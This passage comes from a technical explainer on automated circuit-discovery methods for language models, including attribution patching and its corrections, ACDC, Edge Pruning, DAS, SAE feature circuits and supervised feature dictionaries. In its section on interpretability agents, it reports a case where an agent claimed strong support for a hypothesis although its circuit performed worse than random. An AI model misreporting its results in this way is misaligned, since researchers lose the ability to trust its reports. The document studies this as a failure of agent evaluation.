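(u′ − u) · (1/m) × [g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ],

where u and u′ are the upstream component's clean and corrupted outputs, and gₖ is the gradient at v when the input is k/m clean and the rest corrupted. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so the method needs five backward passes instead of one. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradients on blended inputs are not zero.

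However, blending the whole prompt changes every activation at once, whereas exact patching changes only one. Suppose M = a × b, similar to the AND arrangement described earlier, with both activations equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a alone lowers M by 1, which the clean gradient predicts correctly. Along the blended path, b falls from 1 to 0 together with a, so the average gradient for a is ½ and its score is −½. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients also gives −½. The scores for a and b add up to the effect of corrupting both, but each is only half the effect of patching that activation alone.

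This may help explain a puzzling result. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the exact scores than EAP's, though they correlated better with them, at above 0.8 on every task. EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking, but EAP-IG agreed more often with exact patching on which edges belonged in roughly the top 50.

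EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and much more faithful on some. In subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had not scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block highly, though the task needs it. It also selected many heads without any incoming edges. After Hanna and colleagues pruned these heads, nothing remained of EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits.

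On IOI, circuits chosen by exact patching quickly rose above 0.8 faithfulness, measured by logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. When the task was to name the category a word belongs to, the KL version of EAP-IG produced a more faithful circuit than exact patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because EAP-IG missed important heads that make the right answer less likely, so higher faithfulness doesn't guarantee more accurate scores.

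### Repairs for particular faults

Other methods change how scores travel back through the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe several of them.

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses two faults in the gradient estimate. The first arises when the clean and patched activations fall on different parts of a nonlinear function, as in the examples above. AtP* reduces this error by changing how it handles the softmax for queries and keys. The second arises when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4.9 through another, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient underestimates the first route by 10%, the estimate becomes 4.5 − 4.9 = −0.4, which has the wrong sign and is four times too large. To reduce this error, AtP* removes part of the gradient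 in a step called GradDrop.

GIM, by Edin and colleagues, addresses how the softmax can make gradients understate a token's importance. Attention weights must add up to one, so lowering the weight on one token raises the weights on others, which can partly make up for the loss. GIM leaves out the term that causes this when it passes gradients back through the softmax, and also adjusts the gradients it passes back through normalisation.

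RelP, by Jafari and colleagues, addresses the reliance on local slopes more generally by replacing gradients with propagation coefficients, which determine how much of a score passes back through each operation. EAP-GP, a 2025 variant of edge attribution patching, is meant to reduce the effect of saturation.

Zhang and Wang compared two of these repairs, AtP* and GIM, with plain attribution patching on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, AtP* lowered the relative error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and GIM lowered it to 2.6%. For MLP neurons before their activation function, the error only fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP* and 31.4% with GIM. They had to reimplement AtP* from its published description, so its results may partly reflect their implementation.

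In 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, GIM had a higher error than plain attribution patching on the five heads with the largest true effects. However, GIM was designed to find faithful circuits of edges, so these errors on individual heads do not show that it fails at that purpose.

### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own method estimates the error and adds it back. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in activation. Extending the Taylor expansion by one term gives

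M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. If M(a) = a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the gradient at a = 1 is 2 and δ is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The second derivative is 2, so the missing term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the estimate gives exactly 8.

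A full Hessian would be far too large to compute for a big model, but the correction only needs its product with δ. Zhang and Wang obtain it as follows:

1. Compute the gradient in one backward pass, and keep the record of that computation so that it can be differentiated in turn.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which gives a single number. In the example this is 2a × 2 = 4a.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, here 4.
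4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the first estimate. Here that adds ½ × 4 × 2 = 4.

The same quantity provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a component's reliability score as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|).

R is the size of the correction relative to the estimate, so a low score is good. In the a² example, R = 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, and the error is as large as the estimate. When the remainder is small, R is close to the relative error.

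Neither the score nor the correction can detect a bend that lies further along the path. For max(0, a) at a clean activation of 3, the second derivative is 0, so R is 0 and the correction leaves the wrong estimate of −4 unchanged. In the attention example, the correction moves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, still far from −0.995, but R is about 6, which clearly indicates that the estimate is unreliable.

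When one correction is not enough, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each step. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K² if M is smooth along the path. With five steps, the estimate in the attention example becomes −0.991.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the network downstream of a component responds, not from the nonlinear function at the component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function, f″(z), with the curvature of the whole network's output with respect to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on f″(z) alone left an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

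The conclusion is hard to dispute for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch each head's output after its softmax, so any remaining nonlinearity must be downstream.

For MLP neurons, their own measurements suggest a different explanation. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function but only 4.3% when they patched them after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the extra error seems to come from the activation function. Their local correction, ½ f″(z)δ², also omits how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, a factor the chain rule requires. This could explain much of the mismatch with the network's curvature. Either way, their whole-network correction includes both sources of error because it differentiates through every later layer as well as the activation function.

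### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results for attention heads are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
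| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error on IOI. The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, because the activation changes were too large for the curvature at the starting point to describe the whole path, so the correction overshot. Using more steps fixed the overshoot but left an error of 18%.

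The correction made little difference on factual recall. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact answer as the number of points grows. With equal numbers of backward passes on Gemma-2-2B, their errors were 40.6% and 40.7%. Two different approximations would be unlikely to agree so closely if the remaining error came mainly from using too few steps, so it probably comes mostly from something else.

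A correction can change which heads a search finds. In GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a search that kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend.

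They call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but their labels for the circuit need checking because they also call 9.9 a negative name mover and 10.7 a name mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

With the correction, all of the top 20 heads matched those from exact patching, compared with 95% without it. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed, and its rank correlation with the exact ranking went from 0.568 to 0.567. The correction therefore helps a search only with a few heads near the cutoff. It may help even less with SAE features, because plain attribution patching already correlated with exact patching at 0.9996 or higher on about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small.

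### Flagging and its cost

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with high reliability scores, and correcting only the flagged ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Out of every 100 components, that is about 14 correct flags, 26 false alarms and two missed bad estimates, which is acceptable if checking a component takes little compute.

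In GPT-2 Small, correcting only components with a score of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement on IOI that came from correcting every component, reportedly with 28% of the computation. But computing the score already requires δᵀHδ, and half of that is the one-step correction. A researcher who has scored every component could therefore correct them all with no further computation. Selecting components by score saves work only if the next step requires more computation, as a multi-step correction or exact patching does.

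The savings over integrated gradients are clearer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so following a separate ten-point path for each takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate this would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

They attribute this speed to computing one Hessian product for all components together. However, this product does not exactly isolate each component, because it includes terms for the component's interactions with all the others as well as its own curvature. Patching that component alone would not produce those interaction terms.

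EAP-IG also avoids the extra computation that separate paths require, because it moves all activations along one path. On a single GPU, with 100 examples, scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small (including those of the MLP blocks, the input and the logits) took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG. Speed is therefore hardly a reason to prefer plain EAP for a model of this size.

### Learning the errors from a few exact runs

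*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which patches a small number of components exactly, measures how wrong attribution patching's estimates were for them, and uses those errors to correct the remaining estimates. This works because many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt, and the same components tend to be wrong in the same way across many prompts.

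For a single prompt, Guided-AP sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates and samples the same number from each. It patches the sampled components exactly and adds the median error to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the rest of its budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Adding the mean error instead would let one extreme error distort all the other estimates. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the mean would be 0.124 but the median only 0.03. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine settings.

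Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on MLP neurons in Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The fairest baseline is a method that uses the same computing time to check only the largest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than this baseline's across three tasks. On Alibaba's larger Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower.

The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the components with the largest estimates raised the error on IOI to 1.93 times that of checking alone, evidently because the errors of those components are not typical of the rest.

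Which method is faster depends on the task. On IOI, checking the largest estimates took 16.37 seconds per layer to bring the average error down to 1% of the total effect, while Guided-AP got below that level in 2.08 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, checking the largest estimates was faster, reaching the target in 0.43 seconds against 1.25 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target. Both methods identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so a search for only the top few components would gain little from the extra accuracy.

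When a task has many prompts, Guided-AP learns a correction for each component from earlier prompts and adds it to the component's average estimate. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for attention heads in two Qwen models, without any exact patching on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, one of those two models, the correction increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had measured mostly heads with large estimates, which biased the sample.

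The paper projects that the learned corrections, where they help, save enough computation to make up for the initial computation after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, it recommends exact patching of the components with the largest estimates. A search over 250 pairs of prompts, like that of Venhoff and colleagues, falls below that range.

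## What other automated searches are there?

Most gradient methods score each edge by its effect on an otherwise intact model, so the scores give little information about how edges work in combination. Other searches remove many edges together, or look for directions or learned features instead of edges. Many of these searches require the researcher to supply more than pairs of prompts, such as a hypothesis about the model's algorithm or a dictionary of features for every layer.

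### Deleting edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) is a program that repeats the steps of a hand search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this loop:

1. Start with the whole graph and order its nodes from the logits back to the input.
2. At the first node, replace the activation on one incoming edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
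3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every other edge into that node, then move on to the next node.

With G for the full model, H for the graph so far and e for the edge, the test in step 4 is

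D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Each test starts from the current graph, so small losses can add up. With τ = 0.01, a hundred deletions that each raised the divergence by 0.005 would all pass and together raise it by 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all in the known circuit. On IOI, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

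These results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated edges in the known circuit from other edges. Their measure was the area under a curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and normally 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence as the metric, the AUC was 0.869 on IOI and 0.853 on greater-than. With each task's own metric, it fell to 0.589 and 0.461. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the greater-than task's own metric, so it reflects a well-chosen threshold in a setting where ACDC did poorly overall. Conmy and colleagues joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which makes the AUCs somewhat low but doesn't explain the gap between metrics.

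ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When it used the logit difference on IOI, it found no negative name movers at any threshold, since removing them improves the score. With KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, where the circuit had 443 edges and included heads that the original account leaves out. Some of those heads may matter, because the circuits found by hand are not complete either.

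ACDC also makes errors when components are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), and x and y are both 1. Removing x leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes it. Removing y then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. This is the OR arrangement described earlier, and it is why ACDC may drop backup heads.

The IOI run took eight minutes on one GPU, but only because Conmy and colleagues did not split the heads into queries, keys and values. Larger runs sometimes took several hours. The number of tests grows with the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B has 13 billion parameters and 3.88 million edges, so searching it would take about 120 times as many tests as searching GPT-2 Small. Each test would also run a model more than 100 times as large, so the whole search would take over 10,000 times as much computation.

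### Learning a mask over all the edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They give the edge from component j to component i a mask value zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Component i then reads the sum, over all earlier components j, of

zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ,

where yⱼ is component j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces it with corrupted information. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

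L = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the share of edges removed and t is the target share, which rises during training. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep pushing the masks toward the target.

Each edge is either in a circuit or not, but gradient descent needs values that can change gradually. Bhaskar and colleagues add random noise when they compute the masks, stretch the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many masks therefore end up at exactly 0 or 1, and a threshold such as 0.5 is used to round the rest. Masks on edges alone did not reach high sparsity, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

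They measured the following running times on IOI prompts from many templates, on one GPU:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed. With 200 examples and about 96.6% of edges removed, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching.

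The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs, so the program must store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B. On a task with logical expressions, they found a circuit of 1,041 edges that answered 79.25% of questions correctly, against 82% for the full model. They note that a circuit of this size is still hard to interpret.

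*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes a way to reduce the work by first discarding low-scoring edges with edge attribution patching, then training masks on the rest with Edge Pruning. The first step has to keep a generous number of edges, because gradient-based scores can be low for components that matter in combination with others. The paper gives S-inhibition heads as an example.

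Other methods set the circuit's size directly, without a sparsity penalty. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the forward pass keeps the k attention heads with the highest scores, though researchers still have to choose k. The backward pass treats the scores as continuous so that gradient descent can adjust them.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one set of component scores for all sizes together. Each training step draws a random budget k and adds the same constant to every score, chosen so that the masks, computed as 1/(1 + e^(−x)) from each shifted score x, add up to k. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. One training run produces a ranking that researchers can cut off at any size. Training two older kinds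 of mask separately for each size took about 50 times as much computation.

Learned masks can also fail. When either of two inputs is enough to produce the output (an OR arrangement), a sparsity penalty favours keeping only one. In Conmy and colleagues' test, a mask method called Subnetwork Probing kept only one of the inputs and added several unnecessary nodes.

A mask can also produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference on IOI, some circuits reached a difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Arora and colleagues also maximise the logit difference, so their search may tend to leave out components that lower it, even if the model uses them.

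Conmy and colleagues tested whether the methods find circuits that don't exist by running them on networks with shuffled weights, which could no longer do the task. Every method came much closer to the original model's outputs when it started from the trained network. But Subnetwork Probing also got somewhat closer to those outputs when it started from the shuffled networks, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. Part of its success on a trained model may therefore come from training the mask.

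### Finding a direction as well as a place

The searches above return components or edges, but don't identify which part of an activation carries the information. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace, a small set of directions within the activation. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm that names its variables. For IOI, one variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second.

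Take the usual prompt about Mary and John, in which the repeated name comes second, and a source prompt in which the repeated name comes first. If a subspace holds this variable, swapping in its contents from the source prompt should make the model treat the first name as the repeated one, and its answer should change from "Mary" to "John". DAS computes the swapped activation as

a + RᵀR(a′ − a),

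where a and a′ are the activations on the original and source prompts, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, to make the predicted answer more likely.

For example, let a = (3, 1) and a′ = (1, 5), and let R be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The two activations measure 2.6 and 4.6 along R. The swap adds the difference of 2 to a along R, which gives (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). The new activation matches a′ along R and a in the perpendicular direction.

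To use DAS as a search, researchers repeat the training at each layer and token position and record how often the swap produces the predicted answer on new prompts. This gives a map like the one from activation patching, with a subspace at every point. For GPT-2 Small and a fourteen-token prompt, this takes 168 training runs per variable. Testing each layer and position separately can also miss a variable spread over several tokens.

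Bhaskar and colleagues object that DAS requires the right hypothesis in advance, which is hard to obtain. This matters less for cross-sections, where researchers already know which attribute they want to trace. A more serious concern with subspace patching in general is that a trained subspace can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues (2025), replaces the sweep over token positions with a second neural network. This network receives a description of the attribute, such as the country a city belongs to, and the model's activations on both prompts, then selects the tokens to swap between and constructs the subspace. On the RAVEL benchmark, it can choose positions other than the entity's last token, which is the usual choice. Researchers still choose the layer. Sun and colleagues recognise that such a powerful network might add information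 to the model instead of finding what is there, so they restricted its design to reduce this risk.

### Searching over learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced sparse feature circuits, which divide the model into SAE features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. The method writes each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. It estimates from gradients how much each feature affects the metric, keeps the features above a threshold, and scores the edges between them in the same way. The result can show, for instance, that a feature for plural nouns affects a verb, which is easier to interpret than the name of an attention head.

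This search requires SAEs that are already trained. Marks and colleagues used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream throughout the model, trained on general text instead of the task's prompts. The method can therefore choose among sites that already have SAEs, but it can't be used to decide where to train the first one. If an SAE misses a feature that matters for the task, the information remains in the reconstruction error, ε. Marks and colleagues treat ε as a separate node, so the circuit can show that a site carries important information without identifying that information. Arora and colleagues also score the reconstruction error separately when they search over SAE features.

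Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, use cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Together, these features replace all the MLP blocks.

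For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values in the original run. This makes the paths between features linear, so the weight of an edge is the upstream feature's activation times a fixed coefficient. If a feature has activation 2 and the coefficient is 0.3, the edge contributes 0.6 to the downstream feature. The method then removes nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

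The edge weights are exact for the replacement model, but the original model may compute the answer differently, so researchers have to test the graph by intervening on the original. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of tracing as prompt-specific in their survey of localisation methods. A claim about a whole task would need graphs from many prompts.

Fixing the attention weights also hides part of the computation. For IOI, an attribution graph could show the name passing through a name mover head, but not why that head attends to Mary instead of John, so it would leave out the role of the S-inhibition heads.

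### Searching without corrupted prompts

Matched prompts take work to write, and they limit the search to whatever differs between them. The information flow routes method, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, doesn't need matched prompts because it uses activations from a single forward pass. It starts at the model's prediction and works backwards. At each step it scores the vectors that make up a sum by how close each one is to the total, keeps those that score above a threshold, and does the same for the inputs to the vectors it kept.

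Suppose the total is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The method measures distance by adding up absolute differences, so the total is 6 away from zero. Subtracting each vector separately from the total leaves distances of 2, 4 and 6. The vectors therefore reduce the distance by 4, 2 and 0, and receive shares of 67%, 33% and 0%.

This method takes far less computation than patching every edge, but a vector with a large share may not matter for the answer under study. For example, a component that adds the same vector on every prompt could receive a high score. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so the route does not explain why a head attends to one name rather than another.

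Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learn a mask but replace the corrupted activation with noise. For head i, the later components receive

λᵢhᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)εᵢ,

where hᵢ is the head's output, λᵢ is a learned weight between 0 and 1, and εᵢ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs over a batch of prompts. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus β times a measure of how much information gets through. The heads that keep the highest weights form the circuit. A version for edges works the same way.

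IBCircuit does not need paired prompts, but its result still depends on the prompts in the batch. If every prompt repeats a name, the average keeps that information even when λᵢ is 0, as it does in mean ablation. Researchers therefore still have to decide what should vary among the prompts.

*From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) describes Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), which searches for the attention heads that write a known direction. The direction comes from an SAE feature or from the average activation on prompts about a concept, sometimes minus the average on contrasting prompts. SAMD calculates the cosine similarity between this direction and each head's output, averages it over the prompts, and keeps the K heads with the highest averages. It needs only one forward pass per prompt.

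For the concept "French", they examined all 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT. The five highest-scoring heads were all in layer 16 or later (counting from 1). When they multiplied these heads' outputs by −1, the share of French answers to French questions fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. This intervention is good evidence that the heads affect the output language, whereas the similarity score alone doesn't test what a head does.

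Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a head's output. If the concept's direction is (1, 0), a head that writes (0.01, 0) scores 1, while one that writes (3, 1) scores 0.95, even though it adds 300 times as much in that direction. Heads that prepare the information in another form can score low too. A search for the direction of "Mary" might find the name movers, but there is little reason to expect it to find the S-inhibition heads.

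Layer-by-layer probing ranks sites by how accurately a classifier can read an attribute from them. One forward pass per prompt gives the activations at every site, and the probes are small. Probing GPT-2 Small's residual stream on a fourteen-token prompt takes 168 probes per attribute. The method requires labels instead of corrupted prompts. Its usual failure is to favour sites where the attribute is easy to read but the model no longer uses it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend following it with an intervention.

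The survey by Zhang and colleagues also describes a simpler screen that needs no training. It measures how much each layer's activations differ between contrasting prompts and picks the layers where they differ most. This again requires contrasting prompts, and a large difference, like an accurate probe, does not show that later components use the information.

### Separating token positions

Many edge searches combine all token positions, which can hide that a component has more than one role. In the small model that completes Python docstrings, earlier researchers had found that head 1.4 does two jobs, each at a different position. ACDC found the head but could not distinguish the jobs, because Conmy and colleagues had not split the graph by position. They kept positions together to save computation on the long prompts.

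They did separate token positions in a study of pronouns, with prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". They gave five of the tokens their own nodes and grouped the rest. In the resulting circuit, the MLP block in layer 7 at the word "is" had more incoming edges than any other node. Information about the name apparently collects at this word, which doesn't indicate gender. A search that didn't separate positions could not have revealed this.

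Combining an edge's effects across positions can also hide its importance. If corrupting an edge raises the logit difference by 0.5 at one token and lowers it by 0.5 at another, its combined score is 0, although it matters at both positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) extended edge attribution patching to score each edge separately at each position and to include edges between positions.

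Combining scores by token position is a problem when prompts have different lengths, because the seventh token in one may have a different role from the seventh in another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "verb", and combine scores within a span. A language model can propose and apply the labels. If it draws the boundaries badly, the search will again combine scores from tokens with different roles.

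### Language-model agents

Researchers have started to give interpretability work to agents, which are language models that can run code and use the results to choose their next step. In the main published tests, the agent receives a circuit that has already been found and has to explain what its components do.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests language model agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with interventions such as activation patching. Across four language models, the agent assigned 67% to 79% of components to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The agent's written descriptions were weaker, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.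 The stronger models usually proposed reasonable roles but then designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on published circuits from six earlier analyses. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. It did about as well as the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation. They also found signs that the model had memorised the published findings for at least one task. An agent that reproduces the IOI circuit may be recalling it, so IOI is a poor test of whether agents can find circuits.

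*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closer to testing a search run by an agent. Its replication tasks cover ten well-known problems with documented circuits, and the agent must identify a precise circuit. However, the agent also receives a hypothesis and suggested methods, so it has much more guidance than it would with an unknown circuit. In one example, the agent reported strong support for the hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%, worse than random.

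## How does SAGE find cross-sections without knowing the circuit?

SAGE (Scalable Autoencoder Ground-truth Evaluation) uses a gradient search to choose the sites at which to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Venhoff and colleagues released it in October 2024 so that SAEs could be tested without a circuit already mapped by hand. Makelov and colleagues had earlier compared SAE features with features computed from attribute labels, but they could do so only in the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped it. The 2025 paper *SAGE: An Agentic Explainer Framework* describes an unrelated method for explaining SAE features.

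Researchers need reference features because an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from few features without finding anything meaningful. Toy models with planted features and models trained on board games provide right answers, but an SAE that succeeds there may still fail on language. Makelov and colleagues' reference features come from a real task in a real language model, but obtaining them requires knowing where in the model the task happens.

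### Features computed from labels

A supervised feature dictionary contains one vector for each value of each attribute. It approximates an activation a as

a ≈ ā + u₁ + u₂ + …,

where ā is the average activation over all prompts and each u is the vector for the value that one attribute has in this prompt. For IOI, the sum has one vector for the IO name, one for the S name and one for Pos, the order of the names.

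The simplest version is the mean dictionary. To get the vector for a value, average the activations over all prompts with that value and subtract ā. Suppose a head's output has two entries and depends on two attributes:

| Repeated name came | Repeated name is | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| first | John | (1, 2) |
| first | Mary | (1, −2) |
| second | John | (−1, 2) |
| second | Mary | (−1, −2) |

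The overall average is (0, 0). The activations average (1, 0) for "first", (−1, 0) for "second", (0, 2) for "John" and (0, −2) for "Mary". To change "first" to "second" in the activation (1, 2), we subtract the vector for "first" and add the vector for "second": (1, 2) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 2), which is the activation for "second" and "John".

The mean dictionary gives wrong results when the attributes are correlated. Suppose the data contain three prompts for each of the first and last rows and one for each of the middle two, so that "first" usually goes with "John". The average for "first" is now (1, 1) and the average for "second" is (−1, −1), because each includes part of the name. The same edit gives (1, 2) − (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (−1, 0), which erases the name as well as changing the order.

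A least-squares dictionary avoids this by choosing all the vectors together to minimise the squared error between the activations and their reconstructions. In the example, it recovers (±1, 0) and (0, ±2) from both datasets, because both have an overall average of (0, 0) and those vectors then reconstruct every activation exactly. Makelov and colleagues used mean dictionaries for IOI, where their three attributes vary independently. They recommend least squares in general, and Venhoff and colleagues follow that advice.

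An attribute's mean vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows if no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the activations better than always guessing its most common value. Their length is therefore a sign of whether the attribute is linearly decodable at a site, though not of whether the model uses it there.

Makelov and colleagues give every vector a fixed weight of one, since a name is either in the sentence or not. Venhoff and colleagues let the weights vary, to allow for features that come in degrees. In the example, fixed weights would reconstruct the activation (0.8, 2.4) as (1, 2), while weights of 0.8 and 1.2 reconstruct it exactly. Venhoff and colleagues' printed formula for the best weights omits the subtraction of ā that the minimisation problem requires, which can change the result whenever ā is not zero.

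### What the labelled features achieved on IOI

Makelov and colleagues computed dictionaries from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit. Reconstructing each activation from only three dictionary vectors preserved most of the model's performance. To edit an attribute, they swapped one vector for another at all the heads of a slice. They then compared the model's next word with the one it gave when they instead copied in real activations from a prompt with the attribute's new value. The two words matched in more than 80% of cases in every slice.

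This success depended on the choice of attributes, which they call a crucial modelling decision. The approximation was poor when they described each prompt by its first, second and third name instead of by IO, S and Pos. Using a separate vector for each combination of name and order, such as "Mary, first" and "Mary, second", gave nearly the same reconstructions as the original three attributes.

SAEs did worse than the labelled features. Editing the features of SAEs trained on IOI prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the IO name, but it took edits to more features. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more features to have a clear effect. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the feature directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary IOI-trained SAEs, but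 about as well as the web-text SAEs.

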